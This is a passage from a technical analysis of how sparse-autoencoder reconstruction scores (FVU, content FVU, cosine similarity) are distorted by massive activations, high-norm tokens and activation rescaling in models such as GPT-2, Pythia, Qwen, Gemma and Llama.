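In Qwen and the Pythia models, using the position means repaired only part of the damage, from about a quarter in Pythia-6.9B to about three-quarters in Pythia-1.4B. Qwen's loss was still 4.44. So the value of PC1 in these models must depend on the text in some way that later layers use.

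Earlier research suggests that this dependence might involve massive activations, which occur at a few tokens and create the dominant direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one sufficiently long activation in a text can make a single direction account for most of the activations' squared length. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four of these massive values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, and the model's average accuracy on a set of question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they set the same values to their means instead, accuracy stayed at 69%.

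*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Setting the massive values to zero raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 5.1 to about 9,000, but Phi-4's only from 6.1 to 6.2. Setting them to their means left both perplexities unchanged.

In their mean test, Owen and colleagues replaced massive values only where they occurred, so the edited model still had a massive value on the right tokens. Position means keep this information only if massive values always occur at the same positions. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, according to Sun, Chen and colleagues, but in some other models they also occur at punctuation or at words such as "and" and "of", which can appear anywhere in a text. Qwen and the Pythia models may therefore need PC1 to mark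 which tokens are special, even if its exact value on those tokens matters little. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because neither study of massive activations tested Qwen-2.5-7B or Pythia in this way.

Delisle and Tan also tested whether PC1 carries information about the text's meaning by training linear classifiers on the activations to recognize sentiment, news topic and emotion. With the full activations, average accuracy was 80.0% for GPT-2 and 86.2% for Qwen. With PC1 removed, it was 80.0% and 86.3%. With only PC1, it was 38% and 39%, compared with an average of about 35% for random guessing.

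PC1 does carry information, though. A linear regression on GPT-2's full activations explained 99% of the variance in the log of a token's position, compared with 83% after PC1 was removed. In Llama, removing PC1 reduced the variance a regression could explain in next-token surprisal from 55% to 19%. Part of this drop may come from the first position, where Llama's PC1 value is extreme and there is no earlier text to help predict the next token.

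### Scoring PC1 separately

The deletion results are a reason to keep PC1 in a reconstruction, but they don't justify giving it 97% or 99.9% of the weight in a score, because variance doesn't measure how much a model depends on a direction. In GPT-2, deleting the second principal component raised the loss by 0.29, more than a third of the 0.80 rise from deleting PC1, even though all directions other than PC1 together hold only about 3% of the variance.

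Content FVU alone, by contrast, misses errors in PC1. Suppose an SAE for Qwen reconstructed everything outside PC1 perfectly but set PC1 to its mean on every token. Its content FVU would be 0%, yet replacing the activations with its reconstructions would raise the model's loss to 8.44. Its total FVU would be 99.9%, which would reveal the problem.

Reporting the FVU along PC1, the content FVU and w1 avoids both problems. Readers can compute the total FVU from these three numbers with the weighted average, but can't work backwards from the total alone. Since w1 depends on the text and the passage length, it should be measured on the same tokens as the two FVUs.

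Total FVU is almost useless for measuring what the latents in a bypass SAE learned, and only the content FVU depends on how well they work. The PC1 value comes straight from the original activation, so a bypass SAE for GPT-2 with no active latents would still explain about 97% of the variance, and one for Qwen would explain 99.9%.

Bypass also leaves PC1 out of the latents that researchers study. For GPT-2 this loses little, since the position means work almost as well as the real values. For Qwen, the later layers depend on information in the PC1 value that the position means don't supply, so researchers would have to study it separately. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the PC1 value is almost entirely a measure of the activation's length, with a correlation above 0.999.

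## High-norm tokens in the average

In many models, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for most of the variance because a few tokens have activations with much larger norms than the rest. Excluding the first token of each passage reduces PC1's share of GPT-2's variance from 97% to 4%. The choice of tokens can therefore change an SAE's score severalfold.

### Where massive activations occur

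Sun, Chen and colleagues, who named massive activations in 2024, counted a value as massive if it exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at the same layer. A short text produces about 40,000 values at one layer of LLaMA2-7B, and at most four of them qualify. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2. These values all lie in the same two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and the first period or line break.

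The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. This is why setting massive activations to their means does no harm, even though setting them to zero ruins the model's performance.

### How early layers write them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add huge values to certain coordinates of the residual stream. The values persist because later layers' additions to these coordinates are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. A few layers near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the MLPs of the fourth and fifth layers add the values and the last two of the 28 layers cancel them, so an SAE on the middle layer receives them at full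 size.

The MLPs in these models multiply pairs of projections of their normalized input h. In the MLPs that write massive activations, the two projections in certain pairs use nearly the same direction, s. The product is then close to a square:

output in a massive coordinate ≈ λ (s·h)²,

where λ is a large constant. Normalization gives h a length of √d, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B. If h points in a random direction, its squared projection onto s averages 1. If h points along s, the squared projection is 64², or 4,096. A token aligned with s therefore gets an enormous output while most tokens get almost none. The massive coordinates of a model all share nearly the same s, so they rise together and in nearly fixed ratios.

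A first token can attend only to itself, so each attention sublayer applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector toward s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first but rarely did so elsewhere. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

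### Attention sinks

An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier tokens. The weights add up to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant. In trained models, many heads put most of the weight on the first token or on a delimiter. These tokens, called attention sinks, draw attention without contributing content.

Massive activations make attention sinks easy to form. When layer normalization rescales a token with massive activations, the massive coordinates end up with moderate values and the others shrink almost to zero. Because the massive coordinates have nearly fixed ratios, all such tokens become nearly the same vector. Attention heads can learn to match that vector in any text.

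In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues argued that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on these tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that neither phenomenon requires the other. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs and measured the largest activation and the sink ratio, which tracks how common attention sinks are. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio was 46%. Adding a normalization step after each attention part and MLP reduced the largest activation to 520, but the sink ratio was still 45%. Adding learned gates that depend on the current activation to the attention output nearly eliminated both massive activations and attention sinks. None of these changes made the model worse at predicting text. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also treats the two phenomena as distinct and lists other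 designs that suppress one or both.

Dominant directions therefore result from design choices, and future models may not have them. Gemma 2 already normalizes before and after each attention block and MLP, which may be why its PC1 shares are the lowest of the nine language models that Delisle and Tan scored.

### From a few tokens to a dominant direction

Suppose that a fraction p of tokens share one high-norm activation, at a distance D from the mean of the ordinary tokens. The gap between the two groups adds

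p(1 − p)D²

to the total variance, all of it along the line that joins them. If the ordinary tokens have a variance of 100 spread over many directions, and D is 500, one high-norm token in every 128 adds about 1,940. The line between the groups then holds about 95% of the variance and becomes PC1. This works because the high-norm tokens are nearly identical. If they pointed in many different directions, no single direction would dominate.

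In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that the early MLPs with the largest output along the middle layer's PC1 were those of the fourth and fifth layers, the same two that write the massive activations. Removing the PC1 component from the fourth layer's MLP output raised the model's loss from 2.58 to 10.11.

PC1's share also rises and falls with depth, as massive activations do. In Pythia-160M, it is 5% where tokens enter the model, 93% after the fourth of 12 layers, and 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model, it stays near 5% throughout. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues similarly found that activations in six models collapsed into a few directions at the layers where the start token's norm jumped.

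### Leaving tokens out

If high-norm tokens create PC1, it should no longer dominate when they are left out. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 and its share of the variance after dropping the first position, then after also dropping special tokens, such as the start token some tokenizers put before each passage. For Llama and Gemma, they also ran the models without a start token.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
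|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position is enough in GPT-2 and in Llama with its start token. It does almost nothing in Qwen and the Pythia models, so later tokens must also have massive activations there. The share of high-norm tokens supports this. First positions make up roughly 1.3% of tokens in this text, while high-norm tokens make up 1.4% in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B.

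Without a start token, PC1 stays dominant in Llama even after the first position is removed, so later tokens must have massive activations. In Gemma, PC1 is no longer dominant without the start token, so its dominance seems to depend on that token.

Gemma's 66.7% may still reflect the start token, even though the code dropped the first slot in the array. If padding comes before the text, that slot may hold padding instead. With a limit of 512 tokens instead of 128, dropping the first slot left Gemma's PC1 share unchanged at 70.8%, while dropping special tokens reduced it to 11.8%. Code meant to exclude start tokens should therefore identify them by the token itself rather than by its position in the array.

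### Passage length

Longer passages have fewer first tokens per thousand tokens, so p is smaller. In the example with D = 500, PC1 holds about 95% of the variance if one token in 128 is high-norm, 83% if one in 512 is, and 55% if one in 2,048 is. The score of a fixed SAE can change in the same way. Delisle and Tan tested this on a public SAE for the middle of Pythia-160M, which has 32,768 latents and uses 32 per token.

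| Passage length | PC1 share (w1) | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 tokens | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 tokens | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The same SAE explains 97.6% of the variance on short passages and 88.1% on long ones, while content FVU is slightly better on the long ones. Someone who trained an SAE on long passages and tested it on short ones might conclude that it works better on them, when the main difference is the number of high-norm tokens.

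The PC1 share depends on the actual length of the passages, not the token limit set in the code. Raising that limit from 128 to 512 on ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs lowered Pythia-160M's PC1 share only from 92.4% to 91.1%, because most of the paragraphs are short.

### The Qwen Scope filtering test

Another way to exclude high-norm tokens is to filter by norm, regardless of position. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, removed activations with extremely large norms from its training data to keep training stable. There is no cutoff in the report, but according to it, these outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

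Delisle and Tan scored six of these SAEs on Qwen3-8B, with and without high-norm tokens. For the layer 18 SAE with 50 active latents per token, the filter removed 0.8% of tokens:

| Tokens scored | PC1 share (w1) | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.1% | 23% | 2,077% |
| High-norm tokens removed | 2.5% | 33% | 34% |

With all tokens included, the SAE looks better on total FVU and about 60 times worse on content FVU. If the variance outside PC1 is one unit, the total variance is about 111 units, because PC1 holds 99.1% of it. A total FVU of 22.5% means 25 units of squared error, and a content FVU of 2,077% means 20.8 of these lie outside PC1. The other 4.2 lie along PC1, where the variance is 110 units, so the SAE explains about 96% of the variance there.

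The 0.8% of tokens that the filter removed produced more than 98% of the squared error. At most 2.5% of the ordinary tokens' variance can lie along the old PC1, and the rest is part of the one unit of variance outside PC1, so their total variance is at most about 1.03 units. Their FVU is 33%, so their error is at most 0.34 units, less than 2% of the total.

Removing these high-norm tokens eliminates over 98% of the error but over 99% of the variance, so total FVU rises. Outside PC1, removing them eliminates a much larger share of the error than of the variance, so content FVU falls.

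The large error on high-norm tokens is unsurprising because the SAE's training data contained few or none of them. An input with many times the usual norm probably produces very large latent values, and the SAE was not trained to make their contributions outside PC1 cancel.

High-norm tokens can also change which of two SAEs looks better. At layer 7, total FVU on all tokens was 102% with 50 active latents and 110% with 100, so doubling the number of active latents seemed to make reconstruction worse. Without high-norm tokens, the values were 24% and 21%, so the SAE with 100 active latents was better.

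### What filtering costs in training

Filtering during training could be worth the failures on high-norm tokens if it improved reconstruction of the rest. Delisle and Tan tested this by training SAEs without activations whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median. They compared these SAEs with standard ones on all tokens and on tokens below the cutoff. They also measured the language model's loss when the reconstructions replaced its activations. Each cell gives the result for the standard SAE first and for the SAE trained with filtering second.

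| Model | Total FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, tokens below cutoff | Model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43% / 353% | 13.6% / 13.4% | 4.11 / 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% / 8.0% | 22.9% / 22.8% | 3.20 / 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% / 32% | 27.8% / 34.3% | 2.50 / 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4% / 644% | 19.8% / 19.5% | 3.04 / 3.77 |

Across all tokens, the filtered SAE for GPT-2 has 3.5 times the error of always predicting the mean, while its content FVU on ordinary tokens improves by only 0.2 percentage points. The improvement is similarly small for Pythia and Gemma, and Qwen's reconstructions of ordinary tokens get worse.

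The higher losses show that failures on a few tokens can damage predictions throughout a text, as expected if later tokens depend on the attention sinks. Anyone who inserts a filtered SAE into a model should keep the original activations for tokens the filter would have removed. This requires knowing the filter's cutoff, which is a good reason to publish it.

### Latents and error on high-norm tokens

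On high-norm tokens, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active latents are partly aligned with PC1. How much this matters depends on how much else there is to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan split the mean squared error outside PC1 by token norm:

| Model | High-norm tokens | Error per high-norm token | Error per ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 247 | 576 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 159 | 385 |
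| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 21,004 | 1,167 |

In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, high-norm tokens have less error outside PC1 than ordinary tokens, even though almost every latent is partly aligned with PC1. This fits the finding that high-norm tokens are nearly constant vectors, which leaves little content for the reconstruction to lose. They account for only about 1% of the content error in these two models.

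In Qwen, high-norm tokens are 1.9% of all tokens but account for about a quarter of all content error, because each has 18 times the error of an ordinary token. Most of the error on high-norm tokens seems to come from reconstructing PC1, because it fell by 88%, to 2,506, with PC1 bypass.

### Choosing which tokens to score

Keeping every token in the average tests the SAE on everything the language model processes. If someone plans to replace the model's activations with reconstructions, a failure on the first token matters, and a score that excludes that token would hide it. But a total FVU on all tokens gives little information about how well the SAE reconstructs ordinary text.

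Excluding positions or special tokens is simple and easy to repeat. *Gemma Scope* excludes start, end and padding tokens from its training activations. With the same exclusions, its SAEs mostly have similar total and content FVUs. Some dominance by high-norm tokens remains in the middle layers, where content FVU is about 1.25 times total FVU for Gemma-2-2B and 1.55 times for Gemma-2-9B. For Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models, excluding the first position would appear to solve the problem without doing so.

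Filtering by norm removes high-norm tokens wherever they occur, but it requires choosing a cutoff. At layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm gave the same results, so there must be a wide gap between the norms of these tokens and the rest. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs removed 0.8% of tokens and the highest removed none. Total FVU for the SAE with 50 active latents was 28% with either of the lower cutoffs and 7.4% with the highest.

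It is usually best to score all tokens and report the high-norm and ordinary tokens separately, along with the cutoff and the share of tokens above it. Separate scores show failures on high-norm tokens without letting them determine the score for everything else. This takes almost no extra work, because the evaluation already computes the error on each token.

However, each group's variance needs to be measured around that group's own mean. If 1% of tokens lie 500 away from the rest, they pull the overall mean 5 away from the ordinary tokens' mean. The ordinary tokens' variance is then 125 around the overall mean, compared with 100 around their own. An error of 25 therefore gives an FVU of 20% instead of 25%.

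Two groups may not be enough if the norms vary widely without a clear gap. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares standard SAEs with SAEs that choose latents by cosine similarity, which ignores an activation's norm. Both explain similar shares of the variance overall, but the standard SAE fails on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, which is a far larger group than the filters on Qwen3-8B removed. Many of its latents respond to an activation's norm instead of its direction, and they take up most of the slots for active latents on high-norm tokens. Scores for each quarter of the norm distribution would reveal this failure, while a cutoff at ten times the median could miss it.

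## Rescaling activations and comparing error across layers and models

Researchers often rescale activations before training an SAE. Some multiply every activation by the same constant, some divide each token's activation vector by its length, and some scale each direction separately. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the FVU. Dividing by length changes how much each token counts toward the FVU, and scaling directions separately changes how much each direction counts. With these two methods, the FVU depends on whether researchers compute it before or after undoing the rescaling.

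### One constant for the whole dataset

If every activation and its reconstruction become c times as long, so does every error vector, and therefore

new MSE = c² × old MSE.

The variance also grows by a factor of c², so the FVU, the FVU along PC1, and the content FVU all stay the same.

*Gemma Scope* scales the activations at each layer by a constant so that their mean squared norm is 1. The MSE then equals the uncentered FVU, whose denominator is 1. Another convention sets the mean norm to √d. The two conventions can give different errors when a few tokens have very large norms. If 99% of tokens have a norm of 100 and 1% have a norm of 3,000, the mean norm is 129, but the square root of the mean squared norm is 316. For the same reconstructions, the MSE per coordinate under the √d convention is then six times the MSE under the *Gemma Scope* convention.

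Although the constant can't change the FVU of a finished SAE, it can change which SAE training produces. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* use a design called JumpReLU, in which a latent is active only if its value exceeds a learned threshold. Their training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents),

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Activations ten times as large would make the squared error 100 times as large without changing the number of active latents. With the same λ, the penalty would matter much less and the SAE would use more latents. Rescaling lets the researchers use similar settings for every layer. TopK SAEs have less need of it, because their loss has no sparsity penalty.

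After training, the researchers build the constant into the weights so that the SAE works on activations at their original scale. For a JumpReLU SAE trained on cx, this only requires dividing the encoder and decoder biases and all the thresholds by c. Doing so also divides the latents' values by c and leaves their directions unchanged.

The FVU does depend on scale if it pools several layers that are each scaled by a different constant. This can happen with crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers from one set of latents. Suppose one layer has a variance of 100 and an FVU of 5%, and another has a variance of 1 and an FVU of 30%. Their pooled FVU is 5.3/101, or 5.2%. If the layers were rescaled to have equal variances, it would be 17.5%. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes crosscoders in its collection of SAEs and related models for Google's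 Gemma 3. It normalizes each layer separately, which keeps layers with large activations from dominating the loss.

### Dividing each token by its length

Dividing an activation and its reconstruction by s divides the squared error by s². In the pooled fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), a token whose activation is 50 times as long as the others has 2,500 times their weight. Dividing each activation and its reconstruction by the activation's own length removes this extra weight.

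Suppose that researchers first subtract the dataset mean μ and then divide each activation by its distance from μ. The error on token t becomes err(t)/dist(t), so

normalized MSE = average of err(t)/dist(t),

which is the per-token FVU of the original activations.

Gao and colleagues use a variant of this method that subtracts the average of each activation's own coordinates instead of the dataset mean. They compute reconstruction errors on the normalized activations, so their published scores measure errors in direction but not in length. Their passages are only 64 tokens long, so one token in 64 is a first token with massive activations, but normalization keeps these tokens from dominating the score.

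Delisle and Tan scored one of these GPT-2 SAEs at both scales. Its content FVU was 10.9 times its total FVU at the original scale and 1.03 times after normalization. This ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − w1), so PC1 must account for at least 91% of the variance at the original scale. After normalization, PC1's share could be as low as 3%.

After normalization, the SAE also no longer has to reconstruct the activation's length. To return the reconstruction to the original scale, researchers have to copy the length from the original activation, along with the coordinate average if they subtracted it. Whether a score should ignore errors in length depends on how much the later layers use the length.

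### Whitening

Whitening divides the activation's value along each principal component by that component's standard deviation, so that every component ends up with a variance of one. The error Eᵢ along component i becomes Eᵢ/Vᵢ, and the total variance becomes d. The FVU is then

whitened FVU = (E₁/V₁ + … + E_d/V_d) / d.

After whitening, the FVU is the unweighted average of the directional FVUs. In GPT-2's middle layer, whitening reduces PC1's weight in the score from 97% to 1/768, or 0.13%.

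The drawback of whitening is that a direction with a millionth of PC1's variance counts as much as PC1, even if it contains only noise. Researchers limit this by adding a small constant ε to every variance before dividing. Delisle and Tan set ε to 1/10,000 of the variance along PC1. Directions with much less variance than ε stay small after whitening, so the strength of the whitening depends on how dominant PC1 is.

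In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 has so much variance that ε is about 300 times the average variance of the other components. Whitening therefore mostly shrinks PC1 and a few of the next-largest components, and leaves the rest in nearly their original proportions. In Gemma-2-2B, ε is slightly smaller than the average variance of the other components, so whitening evens out their variances much more.

### Training SAEs on rescaled activations

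Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations rescaled in several ways and compared them with standard SAEs. They undid the rescaling before scoring, so the results below are all at the activations' original scale. "Unit norm" subtracts the dataset mean from each activation and divides the result by its length. "Coordinate normalization" also subtracts the average of each activation's coordinates, which makes it similar to the method of Gao and colleagues. The last column is the language model's loss when the reconstructions replace its activations.

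| Model | Training input | Total FVU | Content FVU | Model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Standard | 0.43% | 13.7% | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | Unit norm | 0.44% | 13.8% | 4.129 |
| GPT-2 | Coordinate normalization | 0.44% | 13.8% | 4.129 |
| GPT-2 | Whitening | 0.49% | 13.4% | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 0.91% | 22.1% | 3.196 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Unit norm | 0.91% | 22.2% | 3.193 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Coordinate normalization | 0.91% | 22.2% | 3.201 |
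| Pythia-1.4B | Whitening | 0.95% | 21.8% | 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Standard | 0.040% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Coordinate normalization | 0.059% | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Whitening | 0.096% | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 4.4% | 19.8% | 3.042 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Coordinate normalization | 4.3% | 19.5% | 3.038 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Whitening | 4.9% | 20.0% | 3.041 |

Per-token normalization made almost no difference to reconstruction in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, but made it much worse in Qwen. This is likely because training on normalized activations penalizes error relative to the activation's norm, and a small relative error on a very high-norm activation is a very large squared error at the original scale. Qwen is most vulnerable because its standard SAEs already have large errors on high-norm tokens.

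Whitening had the opposite effect on Qwen. Total FVU rose to 2.4 times the standard value, but content FVU fell by 39% and the model's loss also fell. Choosing between the two SAEs by total FVU would therefore mean picking the worse one. The total and content FVUs imply that about three-quarters of the whitened SAE's error lies along PC1. The whitened SAE still explains about 99.93% of the variance along PC1, so its extra error there is large only relative to the standard SAE's tiny error.

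PC1 bypass gave nearly the same result on Qwen as whitening. With 63 latents plus the PC1 value, content FVU was 20.2% and the model's loss was 2.465. This makes sense if whitening's main effect in this model is to shrink the largest components.

In the other three models, whitening changed content FVU by less than 2% of its value. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, content FVU improved slightly, but the model's loss got slightly worse. Content FVU was therefore the better guide to loss for Qwen, but not for these two models. The comparison used fewer than 5,000 tokens per model, so differences of a few thousandths in the loss may be noise, though GPT-2's increase of 0.022 is less likely to be.

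Whitening may also make latents more useful in ways that reconstruction scores don't measure. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) tested whitening on TopK SAEs and on ReLU SAEs, the older design that keeps every positive latent. Whitening made reconstruction slightly worse, but it raised accuracy by about 7% for both designs on sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognize a concept from a few latents. ReLU SAEs also improved by 54% and 372% on two tests of whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact, while TopK SAEs showed no significant change.

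Removing PC1 alone does not seem to produce this improvement. When Delisle and Tan tested sparse probing with 20 latents on four text-classification tasks, PC1 bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of eight models. The gain from whitening may instead come from giving more weight to the many directions with little variance, although the two studies trained different SAEs. Saraswatula and Klindt warn that some of these directions may be noise and suggest combining whitening with a method that removes noise.

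### Conventions in released SAEs

Among the main public collections, only the GPT-2 SAEs from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI come with scores computed on activations normalized token by token. *Gemma Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2* rescale each layer's activations by a single constant and build it into the SAE weights. *Gemma Scope* reports the pooled FVU, which the constant doesn't affect.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, also rescales activations by one constant and undoes the rescaling before evaluation. Its formula for "explained variance" doesn't subtract the mean in the denominator, which raises the score. *Qwen-Scope* lists a filter for extreme norms among its training settings, but no rescaling.

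Delisle and Tan scored SAEs from all five collections on the same Wikipedia text, using the pooled formula. They left out start, end and padding tokens for the Gemma and Llama SAEs, as those collections' conventions require. They scored the GPT-2 SAEs on normalized activations. Each row gives the range over several SAEs.

| Model | Total FVU | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12–29% | 1.04–1.25 |
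| Gemma-2-9B | 15–29% | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5–26% | 1.35–2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32–42% | 1.02–1.06 |
| GPT-2, normalized | 15–18% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, all tokens | 6–110% | 4.0–220 |
| Qwen3-8B, high-norm tokens removed | 21–33% | 1.03–1.09 |

Delisle and Tan say that preprocessing helps explain why some ratios are close to 1. For GPT-2, the score at the original scale confirms that normalization is the reason. But the constants in *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope* can't affect the ratio, since they leave both FVUs unchanged. The choice of tokens is a better explanation for these SAEs. Without the first position, PC1 holds only 3% of the variance in Llama's middle layer, which would make the ratio about 1.03.

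Leaving out special tokens is not enough for Gemma-3-1B. At two of the three layers tested, content FVU was still more than twice total FVU, so PC1 must hold at least half the variance of the remaining tokens.

### Error at different depths

Raw MSE can't be compared across layers because activation norms vary too much. *Gemma Scope* notes that they can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and between parts of a layer. If the activations and their reconstructions are both ten times larger in one layer than in another, the MSE is 100 times larger, but the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the same.

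Dividing by the variance solves the problem of units, but PC1's share of the variance also changes with depth. The table below shows this for Pythia-160M, using shares that Delisle and Tan measured. The last column is calculated for hypothetical SAEs that reconstruct PC1 exactly and have a content FVU of 20% at every point.

| Point in Pythia-160M | PC1 share (w1) | Total FVU if content FVU is 20% |
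|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| After layer 2 | 21.0% | 15.8% |
| After layer 3 | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| After layer 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| After layer 9 | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| After layer 11 | 45.4% | 10.9% |
| After layer 12 | 64.0% | 7.2% |
| After the final normalization | 6.0% | 18.8% |

Across layers, the variance explained by these SAEs rises from 81% to 98.7% and then falls back to 81%. This makes the middle layers look much easier to reconstruct, even though every SAE captures the same fraction of the content.

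The final drop from 64% to 6% shows the effect of per-token normalization inside the model, although the learned weights in the final normalization may also contribute. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1's share is already down to 11% after the last layer, before the final normalization. One therefore has to measure w1 at each layer rather than infer it from depth.

The released SAEs for Gemma-3-1B show the same problem in practice. Two of them have 16,384 latents each, with about 61 active per token at layer 13 and 62 at layer 22. The layer 13 SAE appears much better by total FVU (12.4% versus 20.0%), but their content FVUs are almost identical, at 27.4% and 27.3%.

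The same FVU can also represent different amounts of error in different parts of a layer. If an MLP's output has 4% of the residual stream's variance, an SAE that reconstructs that output with an FVU of 20% has an error equal to only 0.8% of the residual stream's variance. *Gemma Scope* found that FVU was roughly similar for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss more than replacing either output did. It suggests that this is because a single MLP or attention output is usually only a small fraction of the residual stream.

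### Comparisons that remain valid

Total FVU usually ranks SAEs correctly if they share the same layer, evaluation tokens and activation scale. The four SAEs that Delisle and Tan scored at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had total FVUs from 17.7% to 24.5%. Each one's content FVU was 1.246 times its total FVU, so both scores rank the SAEs in the same order. Raw MSE would too, because all four total FVUs have the same denominator. Total FVU can rank SAEs incorrectly when they differ in how well they reconstruct PC1, as the standard and whitened SAEs for Qwen do.

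Comparing scores from different papers is much less reliable. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, a *Llama Scope* SAE with 32 active latents has a total FVU of 37.1%, while Delisle and Tan's SAEs, with 64 active latents, have a total FVU of 0.83%. The first figure is 45 times the second, but only the second includes the start token. The content FVUs are 37.8% and 25.5%, and the different numbers of active latents could plausibly explain that gap.

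Content FVU makes comparisons across layers and models fairer, but some activations are still harder to reconstruct than others. Reconstruction with a fixed number of active latents is easier when most of the content lies along a few directions than when it is spread over thousands. The SAE leaves 11.6% of the content variance unexplained in Pythia-70M and 28.2% in Pythia-6.9B, while the 64 principal components after PC1 leave 33.6% and 74.5%. The two SAEs perform about equally well relative to this baseline, with errors 35% and 38% as large. Most of the difference in content FVU therefore seems to come from the larger model's activations, whose content is spread over more directions.

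## Cosine similarity and relative error

A reconstruction can point in the wrong direction or have the wrong length. MSE and FVU combine these two errors, while cosine similarity measures only direction and the norm ratio measures only length. Cosine similarity and the norm ratio together determine the relative error, which is the squared error on a token divided by that token's squared norm.

### Direction, length and error

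For one token with activation x and reconstruction x̂, let

c = (x·x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖) be the cosine similarity,

r = ‖x̂‖ / ‖x‖ be the norm ratio.

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² expands to ‖x‖² − 2(x·x̂) + ‖x̂‖². Dividing by ‖x‖² gives

relative error = 1 − 2rc + r² = (1 − c²) + (r − c)².

The first term in the last expression depends only on direction. The second is zero when r = c, so for a positive cosine, adjusting the length can reduce the relative error to 1 − c² but no further. This minimum is 19% for a cosine of 0.90, about 10% for 0.95, and about 2% for 0.99.

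Suppose an SAE reconstructs (3, 4) as (4, 3). The lengths match, so r is 1, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The relative error is 2/25, or 8%. Shortening the reconstruction by 4% would reduce the error to 7.84%. The best length is shorter than the original unless the direction is perfect, because lengthening the reconstruction also lengthens its component perpendicular to the original.

The measures ignore different changes to the data:

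| Change | MSE | FVU | Cosine | Norm ratio | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply only the reconstructions by a constant | changes | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Multiply each token's activation and reconstruction by that token's own constant | changes | changes | same | same | same |
| Multiply all activations and reconstructions by one constant | changes | same | same | same | same |
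| Add one fixed vector to all activations and reconstructions | same | same | changes | changes | changes |

The case in the second row is the main reason to use cosine similarity. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a study of how removing weights from a model affects SAEs, recommends it for errors that preserve length but distort direction, and describes these errors as appearing benign under MSE. That is true only for short activations. If r is 1, the squared error is 2(1 − c)‖x‖², so a wrong direction raises MSE in proportion to the token's squared norm. A token of norm 1 with a cosine of 0.5 adds as much squared error as a token of norm 50 with a cosine of 0.9998. An average of cosines would show the failure on the short token much more clearly.

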